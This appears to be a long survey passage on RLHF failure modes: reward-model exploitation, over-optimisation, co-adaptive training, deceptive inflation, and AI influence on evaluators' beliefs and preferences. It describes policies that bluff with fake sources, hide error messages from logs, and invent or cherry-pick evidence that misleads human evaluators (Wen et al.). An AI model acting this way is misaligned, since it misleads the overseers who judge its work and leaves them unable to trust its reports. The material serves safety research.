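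Suppose that labellers who checked the sources would give bluffing answers a score of −1. The reward model could still give them a 3 because its training data contains so few of them. Only about two in 100 pairs of answers from the reference policy compare a bluffing answer with another kind, so the reward model may score bluffing answers by their resemblance to good answers that cite real sources.

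After training, the policy exploits the reward model by bluffing so often that about 50 of every 100 pairs compare a bluffing answer with another kind. If labellers check the sources, these comparisons correct the reward model, lowering its score for bluffing to −1. Training from the same reference policy then gives 83% correct answers, 17% vague ones and 0.04% bluffing ones.

If the labellers don't check the sources, they too fall for the bluffing answers. Their choices then support the score of 3, and the policy keeps bluffing 54% of the time. More labels from the same people would only confirm the error.

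Once a correction succeeds, labellers also see few examples of the behaviour it corrected. When bluffing answers are down to 0.04%, fewer than one pair in 1,000 includes one. A reward model trained only on the newest labels could then make the original mistake again, much as the apple-picker in Cleanup began to reward missed shots once its partner had stopped missing. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by fitting the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

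### Collecting labels throughout training

In their system, the policy, the labellers and the reward model work at the same time, whereas *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a version in which they take turns.

Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks, even though the ordinary learner had the true reward. They also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

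To test whether the timing of the labels mattered, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training and then froze the reward model. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally could repeat endlessly. They explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because the agent's behaviour changed after labelling stopped. An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few winning shots.

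The labels in this test came from a program that compared clips by their true reward, so the labeller made no mistakes. A frozen reward model still failed because the labels came from the wrong stage of training.

Continuous labelling still requires a choice about how to spread the labels over time. Christiano and colleagues collected many early on to give the policy a good start, then gradually slowed down. They also trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random. Selecting clips by disagreement also cannot reveal a mistake that all the models share. If they all gave bluffing answers a 3, their agreement would make those answers a low priority for labelling.

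### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its outputs falls. This happens in the example if the reward model stays frozen and the penalty weight falls. The true scores are 0 for vague answers, 1 for correct ones and −1 for bluffing ones.

| Penalty weight | Bluffing answers | Average learned score | Average true score |
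|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 11% | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 1.99 | −0.15 |
| 0.25 | 99% | 2.97 | −0.97 |

Training helps at first because correct answers replace vague ones. With a weaker penalty, bluffing answers dominate and the policy becomes worse than the reference policy. The learned score rises throughout, so a developer watching only that score would not know when to stop.

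*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reported in 2020 that labellers' ratings of the policy's summaries first rose and then fell as the policy was optimised harder against the reward model. Studying this effect with people is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton later used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* describes. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's judgements, then trained the policy against that second model. The gold model's scores for the policy also rose and then fell. Because this method treats the gold model's judgements as the truth, it can show what happens when a reward model imitates its labeller imperfectly, but not what happens when the labeller is wrong.

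### Rewards that anticipate the policy's response

Most RLHF systems alternate between updating the reward model and updating the policy, and each update treats the other side as fixed. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, treat RLHF as bilevel optimisation instead:

- Upper level: choose the reward model's parameters ν to maximise G(ν, θ*(ν)).
- Lower level: θ*(ν) is the policy that earns the highest return under the reward model with parameters ν.

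G measures how well the reward model predicts people's choices between clips that the policy θ*(ν) produces. The parameters ν therefore affect G in two ways. They change the reward model's predictions, and they change the policy, which changes the clips that people compare. If c is a pair of clips with its label and U_ν(c) is the log probability that the reward model gives to that label, the gradient is

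∇G = E[∇U_ν(c)] + E[U_ν(c) × ∇ log P(c; θ*(ν))]

where both derivatives are with respect to ν. Ordinary alternating training uses only the first term, which improves predictions for the clips at hand. The second term accounts for how a change in the reward will alter future clips. It depends on how far the best policy moves when the reward changes, which Chakraborty and colleagues obtain from

∇θ*(ν) = −(∇²_νθ V)(∇²_θ V)⁻¹

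V is the policy's return under the current reward model, and the two factors contain second derivatives of V. Like LIO, the PARL algorithm only approximates the learner's full response. PARL does this with a limited number of policy steps.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average squared size of the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds. The algorithm therefore approaches a point where small changes no longer help, though not necessarily the best solution. The proof assumes a unique best policy for each reward function and exact values for quantities that a real system would have to estimate from samples. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) notes that most theory in this area also assumes an unconstrained policy.

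In simulated robotics tasks, the PARL algorithm needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods. It learned to open a door within a training period in which PEBBLE, an earlier method, stopped making progress. The teachers were all programs designed to imitate some human weaknesses, such as short-sightedness and occasional mistakes.

G measures how well the reward model predicts labels, not how well the policy behaves. If two clips are equally good, the label is a coin toss and the expected log probability is −0.69. If one clip's reward is higher by 2 and the reward model predicts this correctly, the expected value rises to −0.37. The second term in the gradient could therefore favour rewards that make the policy produce clips of uneven quality, since their labels are easier to predict. PARL's general formulation also allows other objectives, and its policies did well on the true reward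 in these experiments. But anticipating the policy's response can't replace information missing from the labels. If nobody has checked the sources in bluffing answers, neither term in the gradient contains what a check would have found.

Either the reward designer or the policy can move first. In PARL the reward designer leads and the policy follows. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a 2024 method, STA-RLHF, in which the language model leads and the reward model follows. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) uses the same order for systems that train the reward model almost to completion between policy updates. The reward model then fits whatever data the policy produces, so a policy that fully acted as leader would choose its outputs partly for their effect on its future rewards. In the example, it might bluff rarely enough that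 few comparisons exposed the bluffing answers, which would then keep their high score for longer. The standard policy-gradient update does not account for this effect.

### A game between two policies

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses a Stackelberg game for a different purpose, and both players are policies. The leader writes an answer, and the follower sees it and tries to write a better one. A fixed preference model judges which is better. The leader learns to write answers that are hard to improve on, and users can ask the follower for a revision.

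This method avoids giving each answer a single score, which matters when a group's preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, so no set of scores fits all three results.

The scores a reward model learns here depend on which pairs people compare. If they compare only A with B and B with C, A gets the highest score, and the model predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C when only a third do. If they never compare A with B, B gets the highest score, and if they never compare B with C, C does. In RLHF, the policy influences which pairs people see, so it can change which option scores highest even if every labeller is careful and nobody's preferences change.

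Pásztor and colleagues first tested the method on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The follower's answers beat the leader's 60.5% of the time and those of a standard RLHF method 65.6% of the time. These figures come from the preference model that the policies trained on, so they cannot show whether the policies exploited its errors.

A test on a model with 8 billion parameters gives better evidence because it used an outside judge, GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat ability, the starting model won 8.8% of comparisons after a correction for length, the leader 35.0% and the follower 44.6%. But the follower obeyed only 61.9% of prompts with checkable instructions, such as a required format, compared with 67.5% for the starting model. When the starting model had to revise an earlier answer, it obeyed only 59.9%, so the longer prompt may explain the follower's lower score.

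The preference model stays fixed throughout this game, so the policies' answers do not change how it scores them. If it favours bluffing answers, both policies can learn to bluff.

### Training both models together

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, updates the reward model at every step while training small language models to solve maths problems. It compares this method with using a frozen reward model and with using a rule-based program that checks final answers. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests.

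| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Checking program alone | Frozen reward model | Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.9% | 57.5% | 38.9% | 58.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 38.5% | 42.2% | 24.8% | 42.7% |

(The paper gives 38.9% for Qwen with the frozen reward model, but the five results it lists average 29.2%. Accuracy fell sharply on either figure.)

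With the frozen reward model, the policy's reward climbed to nearly 1, the maximum, while its accuracy on one test fell from 58% to below 52%. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

The information that prevented the collapse came from the checking program. The program often rejects correct answers because of their format, but 345 of the 360 answers it accepted in a test were correct. At each step, Cooper takes an accepted answer from the current policy as a good example. Another language model rewrites it to end with a wrong answer, and the reward model learns to score the original higher.

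Cooper outperformed the checking program alone by only about half a percentage point, so the experiment is weak evidence that joint training is better than using the checking program directly. It is good evidence that a policy can exploit a frozen reward model, although Hong and colleagues set the penalty for leaving the reference policy very low, at 0.001, and a stronger penalty might have prevented some of the damage.

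Many tasks have no such program. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, therefore tried to update the reward model without new outside labels. They first trained a policy on pairs of answers that the reward model had ranked. They then paired an answer from the policy before this training with one from after it, assumed that the newer answer was better, and trained the reward model on these pairs. They also mixed in pairs that the original reward model had ranked, which helped preserve what it had already learned.

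On AlpacaEval 2, the policy's length-corrected win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of a similar method with a frozen reward model. The reward model improved from 84.7% to 87.0% on RewardBench, a test of how well such models pick the better answer. Nearly all of this gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. The updated reward model was also better than the original at training a different language model, so its improvement was not limited to the policy it was trained alongside.

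The tests were independent of the two models, so these gains are good evidence that the method can work over a few rounds. Shi and colleagues warn that over-optimisation may occur if the rounds continue without limit.

### How two models can drift together

To see why, suppose that in the bluffing example a team applies the basic Mutual-Taught rule and treats every answer from the new policy as better than an answer from the reference policy. The chance that the new answer is a bluff and the old one is correct is 0.54 × 0.39, or about 0.21. The chance of the reverse is 0.38 × 0.01, or about 0.004. The team therefore labels a bluff as better than a correct answer about 55 times as often as the reverse, which the Bradley-Terry model converts into a score gap of 4, up from 2.

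The other gaps also double, because this rule divides every gap by the penalty weight of 0.5. The scores become 0, 2 and 6, and the next policy, trained from the same reference policy, bluffs 99% of the time. The new labels add no information and only amplify the differences between the old reward model's scores. If the original scores had been 0, 1 and −1, the same process would have produced a policy that answered correctly 97% of the time. Mutual-Taught may have worked because its initial reward model was mostly right.

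Shi and colleagues use two safeguards, but both rely on the reward model's scores, so bluffing answers would pass them. They discard pairs in which the newer answer scores much lower, and they stop if too few new answers score higher than the old ones.

This table compares ways to update the reward model after the first policy has learned to bluff. Each new policy starts from the original reference policy.

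| Source of new labels | Bluffing score after the update | Bluffing answers from the next policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen reward model) | 3 | 54% |
| People who check sources | −1 | 0.04% |
| People whom bluffing fools | 3 | 54% |
| The rule that newer answers are better | 6 | 99% |

Some researchers have proposed setting the two sides against each other. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Cheng et al., 2024) trains the language model and the reward model in turn as opponents in a game. Paul Bricman's 2022 proposal for "oversight leagues" involves a group of agents and evaluators. The agents learn to win the evaluators' approval, and the evaluators learn to resist manipulation, so that the evaluators' ability grows along with the agents'.

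In the example, a league that keeps old agents would still produce bluffing answers after the newest policy had given them up, so evaluators would continue to learn from those answers. Having several evaluators also makes it harder for an agent to succeed by exploiting one evaluator's quirks.

The main objection is that a league needs some way to decide whether an evaluator was right. If all the evaluators learned from people who never checked sources, they would share the same error, and more competition would only make the agents' unsupported claims more convincing. Evaluators rewarded for catching these claims would still need reliable judges, because they would be seeking rewards too.

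Drift of this kind can also be hard to notice. Hong and colleagues report that Cooper's reward model stayed close to 89.7% accurate on a standard test throughout training. But the frozen reward model had scored 89.4% on the same test, and the policy trained with it still learned to exploit its errors. The test used a fixed set of answers, while the policy had begun to produce different ones. To detect drift, a developer needs fresh judgements of the current policy's answers, from a source that does not share the reward model's errors.

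## How a learner can change what its evaluator believes

Fresh judgements of a policy's current behaviour can still be wrong if evaluators see only part of what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early case in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched it on video and sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. They wanted the hand to grasp the ball throughout, but in those cases they wrongly believed it had.

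### What the evaluator sees

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this kind of mistake. Let s be everything that happens in an episode and o(s) the part that the evaluator observes, such as a video or a log file. Different episodes can produce the same observations, so the evaluator has a belief B(s′ | o), the probability they give to episode s′ after observing o. The evaluator then values an episode at its average return under this belief:

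G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′), summed over all episodes s′

G is an episode's true return by the evaluator's own standards, and G_obs is how good the episode looks to the evaluator. When the evaluator compares two episodes, it chooses between them according to the Bradley-Terry model, with G_obs in place of G.

Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. If a given episode always produces the same observations and there are unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns G_obs instead of G, up to a constant that does not affect which policy is best. It therefore favours the policy with the highest J_obs, the average of G_obs over the policy's episodes, rather than the one with the highest true average return, J.

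The evaluator in this model has stable goals and calculates averages correctly. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad with real people. They also show that the gap between J_obs and J would disappear if the evaluator knew the exact policy, understood the environment and reasoned perfectly. Such an evaluator would estimate the policy's average return correctly, even without watching it.

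### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can value an episode too highly or not highly enough. The overestimation error E⁺ is G_obs − G when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The underestimation error E⁻ is G − G_obs when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Averaged over a policy's episodes, they give

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

A policy can thus look better by doing better work, by increasing the evaluator's overestimate or by reducing their underestimate. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy π with a truly optimal policy π*:

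- Deceptive inflation makes results look better than they are. It requires E⁺(π) > E⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*).
- Overjustification pays a cost to make good work visible. It requires E⁻(π) < E⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*).

In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrates both with an example from his childhood. A boy who has to clean the house but wants to go out and play might sweep dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. He might also carry his broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents can see him working. This is overjustification, because the detour slows the cleaning and disturbs them while they watch television.

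Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever RLHF leads to the wrong policy in their model. More exactly, suppose observations are deterministic, π_obs is optimal under ordinary RLHF but not truly optimal, and π* is truly optimal but not optimal under RLHF. Then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

This follows from the equation for J_obs. π_obs has a higher J_obs than π* but a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. Deceptive inflation is a higher E⁺ with a higher J_obs, and overjustification is a lower E⁻ with a lower J, so π_obs must show at least one of them.

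### An installation that may fail

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only a log. The driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log, but successes still appear there. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so each one subtracts an extra 1.

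If only the driver appears in the log, the agent may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or hidden a failure, for a return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely estimates the return at −2. If the failure is visible, the return is 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore lowers the true return from −4 to −5 but raises the evaluator's estimate from −4 to −2.

The table shows the averages when CUDA installs successfully half the time.

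| After installing the driver, the agent | True return J | Apparent return J_obs | Overestimate E⁺ | Underestimate E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The agent that logs its errors would serve the evaluator best, but ordinary RLHF favours the one that hides them. Hiding errors is deceptive inflation because it raises the evaluator's overestimate of the return from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent return from 3.5 to 4.5. When Lang and colleagues trained a reward model on a simulated evaluator's choices, the resulting policy hid errors.

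A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. The agent no longer benefits from hiding errors once the evaluator thinks the probability that a log with only the driver hides a failure is above five in six. But suspicion can cause overjustification instead. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the evaluator thinks a log with only the driver has a 90% chance of hiding a failure. The agent should stop after the driver, for a true return of 1, but the evaluator's suspicion gives stopping an apparent return of −4.4. Attempting to install CUDA with errors logged has a true and apparent return of −2.5, so RLHF favours it. The agent then makes an attempt that will probably fail, because the evaluator can at least see from the log that it hid nothing.

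The evaluator's belief stays fixed in these calculations. If the evaluator sometimes found out what had really happened, they would grow more suspicious as the agent hid more failures and less suspicious once it logged everything. Hiding and suspicion might then rise and fall in cycles, as with the flattering model and the giver who tires of flattery.

### What the definitions count as deception

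The agent in this example does not need to know that it has an evaluator. Emmons tells Filan that the researchers deliberately left the agent's reasoning out of the definition. They call it deceptive when a policy learns by trial and error to do things that give people false beliefs and higher estimates of its work. An agent can therefore produce deceptive inflation while being a reward-seeker only in the broad sense, not the strict one.

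The definition depends heavily on the policy chosen for comparison. Filan points out that an optimal policy might explain a great deal to the person, so an ordinary policy that explained less could count as deceptive. Emmons replies that the researchers considered allowing other comparison policies but worried that a poor choice would change what the definition meant. He also believes the theorem would fail for an arbitrary comparison policy, though he has not checked the proof.

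Overjustification covers more than its name suggests, because an agent can meet the definition without making any good work visible. In another of the paper's examples, an agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, an add-on whose normal installation leaves a message only if it fails. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means success will rate an agent highly for skipping NumPy altogether. The evaluator overestimates this agent, so the agent's behaviour is deceptive inflation. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because the evaluator would have slightly underestimated an agent that installed NumPy quietly but never underestimates one that skips it.

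When an agent makes its work visible, the benefit may outweigh the loss in true return. Filan suggests that people who worry about what their agent is doing, or who are designing its successor, may welcome the extra information. The definition treats this behavior as a loss because the true return covers only the current task.

### An experiment with human evaluators

Evaluators who can see everything may still lack the time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how RLHF affects such evaluators' judgements.

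In their first task, a language model chose answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choices. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 against two reward models. One had learned from people's untimed judgements of similar answers and arguments. The other was a general reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers.

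The second task was programming, with another model of 7 billion parameters. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they first watched how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, although a correct program had to pass all the problem's tests, 34 on average.

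People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions for each task, without being told which model had produced them. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question to judge the passages, and 10 students had ten minutes per question to judge the programs and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements, so they had good reason to be accurate.

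| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

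The models' accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it failed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time about questions with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing.

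Wen and colleagues call this effect "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended") because nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. After RLHF, the question-answering model invented or cherry-picked evidence to support its answers and made consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote partly incorrect programs that passed all the evaluators' own tests. Its code was also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

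The evaluators' approval and overestimation both rose while their aim stayed the same. This fits the pattern of deceptive inflation, although the comparison is with the model before RLHF, not with an optimal policy.

The experiment with the general reward model is the best evidence about ordinary RLHF, because many developers accept Chatbot Arena as a source of human preferences. In the programming experiment, the researchers built the reward to resemble a hurried evaluator. Its correlation with people's judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person and another. But when a model can earn its whole reward from two easy tests, training gives it little incentive to write programs that pass the others. The programming result therefore shows what happens when training rewards what hurried people check, but it is weaker evidence about reward models trained on human choices.

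These 2024 results come from models that were small even then. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes, but it might also defend the ones it does make more convincingly, so the percentages cannot be used as estimates for current systems.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The same method had scored 99.3% on a standard measure of detection with a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger was present. With the models trained by ordinary RLHF, it did no better than chance. A method that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading behaviour that training produces unintentionally.

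### When changing a belief is useful to the agent

Causal influence diagrams help people work out in advance whether an agent could gain by changing someone's belief. In these diagrams, points represent variables, such as the agent's decision and its reward, and arrows show which variables affect which others. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets two conditions for an event to be an instrumental goal, or a way to obtain reward. The agent must be able to cause the event, and the event must increase the reward the agent observes.

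In the CUDA example, both conditions require an unbroken chain of arrows:

agent's command → log → evaluator's belief → feedback → reward

If any arrow in the chain is missing, the agent gains nothing by changing the evaluator's belief. If the chain is unbroken, the agent might still gain nothing. For example, the chain is the same whether the evaluator's suspicion is 50% or 90%, but hiding errors raises the apparent return only at 50%. For this reason, the 2019 paper uses diagrams only to rule out instrumental goals.

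An agent may have an incentive to do something and still not do it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives tests for identifying incentives in any diagram with a single decision. The tests need no details of how the agent works, but they assume it is clever enough to do whatever helps it reach its goal. A chess player often has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen, for example, but a beginner may not see how.

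The arrows in the diagram must also be correct, because two diagrams can fit the same probabilities when only one shows the correct incentives. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives examples. A developer who knows only that certain logs tend to occur with high ratings cannot tell whether the logs caused the ratings, or therefore whether an agent would gain by changing its logs.

A frozen reward model complicates the analysis, because the agent's reward during training no longer depends on anyone's current belief. The agent's command affects the episode, and the reward model scores the episode. A diagram of this stage would correctly show no incentive to change what a person believes. The agent may still learn to hide errors, because the reward model learned from people who rated episodes with hidden errors highly. The agent's logs will then mislead the next person who reads them.

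One response is to train the agent on an objective that leaves out any benefit it obtains by affecting certain parts of its environment. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes this for "delicate" parts, which an agent should not use as a means to its goal. An evaluator's belief is difficult to treat this way because it has to respond to the agent's behaviour for feedback to be useful. An honest report of success and a misleading log both change the belief, so a designer would have to remove the misleading influence and keep the honest one.

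### Crediting the behaviour that the person believed in

Another response is to leave the evaluator's belief unchanged and interpret their feedback differently. If the evaluator praised the robot hand because they believed it had grasped the ball, the praise is evidence that they value grasping. A learner that knows about this belief can attribute the praise to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball.

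Lang and colleagues work out how much a learner could recover if it knew the evaluator's belief B exactly and had unlimited comparisons. Every return function that fits the comparisons has the form

G + G′ + c

where G is the true return and c is a constant. G′ is any return function that some reward function could produce and whose average under B is zero for every possible observation. They call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the true return up to a constant.

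Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Feedback therefore reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks both are equally likely, the evaluator's choices fit a value of 10 for each, but they fit equally well with 0 for a success with normal logging and 20 for a success with errors suppressed. A learner that settled on the second pair of values would suppress error messages, even though it knew exactly what the evaluator believed.

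The NumPy example has no such ambiguity. Across the two examples, Lang and colleagues tested four settings where ordinary RLHF had led to the wrong policy. Accounting for the evaluator's belief led to the right policy in three of them, though in one of the three, a CUDA setting, ambiguity remained and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred return.

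Nobody has a belief about every possible course of events in a complex environment, however. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security flaw. The true return and the evaluator's feedback are then

G = Σ λ_i R_i and feedback = Σ ε_i R_i, summed over all features i

Here λ_i is how strongly feature i is actually present, ε_i is how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and R_i is how much the evaluator values it. The learner is assumed to know λ and ε and has to find R.

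In a simplified version of one of their examples, with invented numbers, an evaluator values valid code at 3 and a security flaw at −5.

| Program | Actual features | What the evaluator believes | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Valid | Valid | 3 |
| B | Valid, with a flaw | Valid | 3 |
| C | Valid, with a flaw | Valid, with a flaw | −2 |

A learner that saw only A and B and ignored beliefs would conclude that a flaw doesn't affect the score, since both programs received a 3. A learner that took beliefs into account would attribute both scores to validity and conclude nothing about flaws. It could still end up rewarding them, because values of −5, 0 and +5 for a flaw would all fit the scores. It could infer the value of −5 from program C, where the evaluator noticed the flaw and gave a score 5 lower. A learner that ignored beliefs could not explain why B and C received different scores,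 since their actual features are the same.

Lang and Forré prove a general condition for recovering the true return. It is enough that the actual features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believed were present in the examples they judged:

λ(behaviour) = Σ Z_o × ε(o), summed over all judged examples o

The weights Z_o may be positive or negative. A flawed program meets the condition if the evaluator has recognised a flaw in at least one suitable example, even if they missed flaws elsewhere. If they have never recognised one, more feedback of the same kind will not reveal how much they mind such flaws.

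Prior knowledge can make up for missing feedback. In another example, a learner has to find out how much a child likes four features of stories, which would normally take feedback on at least four stories. Three are enough if the learner already knows that the child's liking for scary stories is exactly the opposite of their liking for moral lessons.

Lang and Forré take the set of judged examples as given. In RLHF, a policy that got better at disguising flaws would stop producing examples that meet the condition. The learner would then need to keep older comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did.

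The method also requires knowledge of flaws that the evaluator missed. Lang and Forré suggest that a highly capable AI model could supply it. The model's internal representation of a program would stand in for the actual features, and an adapted version of the model would imitate what the evaluator notices. The learner could do without the evaluator's exact list of features if this substitute "covers" the true belief model, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows. If the substitute also leaves no ambiguity, it recovers the true return. A substitute that allows too many possibilities may leave more ambiguity than the true model would.

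Lang and Forré call the imitation step the most speculative part of their proposal, which they have not tested. One of their ideas is to prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator. The prompt might change the model's answers without changing its internal representations, since other researchers have found that a model's internal activity can sometimes reveal whether a statement is true even when its output is wrong. The imitation might then represent a flaw that the evaluator missed, and the learner would treat the evaluator's approval of the program as approval of the flaw.

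## How a learner can change what its evaluator wants

A changed preference, unlike a false belief, remains after the person learns the facts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Training has rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health earns more reward than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self might be horrified.

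### A person whose reward function can change

The paper's model, the Dynamic Reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), has a set of world states s, a set of actions a for the AI and a set of cognitive states θ for the person. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Two functions complete the model:

- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the AI takes action a.
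- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that the person in cognitive state θ would give to that step.

The learner can influence the person through the transition function T, because an action can change the person as well as the world. Each reward function also applies to outcomes at other times, so a person can object today to something they would welcome after their reward function changes.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently scores a step 10 if the AI leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him a theory. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would score being left alone −100 and being shown a theory 100. No policy is best by both sets of scores, which makes the problem "normatively ambiguous".

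Under one definition, a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of their future cognitive states compared with a policy of inaction. This covers side effects as well as changes that help the AI earn reward. The inaction baseline is hard to choose for a system such as a news feed, which has to show something.

### Ten evenings of television

The paper compares eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose values count. An example with invented numbers shows how they work. A recommender chooses what a viewer watches for ten evenings. It can leave the viewer's tastes alone and show documentaries, or spend the first evening getting the viewer hooked on gossip shows and show those for the other nine.

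| One evening of | Score by the old values | Score by the new values |
|---|---|---|
| documentaries | 1 | 0 |
| getting hooked | 0 | 0 |
| gossip shows | 0 | 2 |

Leaving the viewer alone therefore totals 10 by the old values and 0 by the new ones, while influencing the viewer totals 0 by the old values and 18 by the new ones.

| Notion of alignment | Values that count | Leaving alone | Influence |
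|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The viewer's values at each step | 10 | 18 |
| Final reward | The viewer's values at the end | 10 | 18 |
| Myopic reward | The viewer's current values, for the next step only | 1 | 0 |
| Constrained real-time reward | The viewer's values at each step, which the AI may not influence | 10 | Forbidden |
| Initial reward | The viewer's values at the start | 10 | 0 |
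| Natural shifts reward | The values the viewer would have had at each step without the AI | 10 | 0 |
| Privileged reward | Values that the designer selects | 10 (old) or 0 (new) | 0 (old) or 18 (new) |
| ParetoUD | All the values the viewer could come to have | 10 and 0 | 0 and 18, so rejected |

Only real-time and final reward always favour influence here, but most of the others permit it in different circumstances.

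### Scoring by the values a person has along the way

Real-time reward is the sum of R_θt over all steps, where R_θt is the reward the person gives at step t in their cognitive state at that moment. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to maximising this sum, since every click reflects what the user wants when clicking. In Bob's case, influencing him earns more reward than leaving him alone if the interaction lasts at least three steps. Over three steps, influence gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone gives 30.

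The paper proves a more general result for problems with two reward functions, predictable transitions and a change that the AI cannot undo. If the long-run average reward after influence is higher than the best average without it, real-time reward favours influence once the horizon is long enough. A large initial penalty only makes the required horizon longer. If hooking the viewer scored −50 instead of 0, influence would still score higher over any period longer than 52 evenings.

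Final reward applies the person's last values to the whole course of events, so objections they no longer hold don't count. If the first evening were unpleasant enough to score −20 by the old values, real-time reward for influence would fall from 18 to −2, and the recommender would leave the viewer alone. Final reward would still be 18, because the viewer looks back with the new values and scores that evening 0. For Bob, final reward favours influence even with a horizon of one step.

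The researchers think standard RLHF for language models resembles final reward, because labellers judge an answer after reading it. Anything in the answer that sways them, such as flattery or an air of authority, has already done so by the time they choose.

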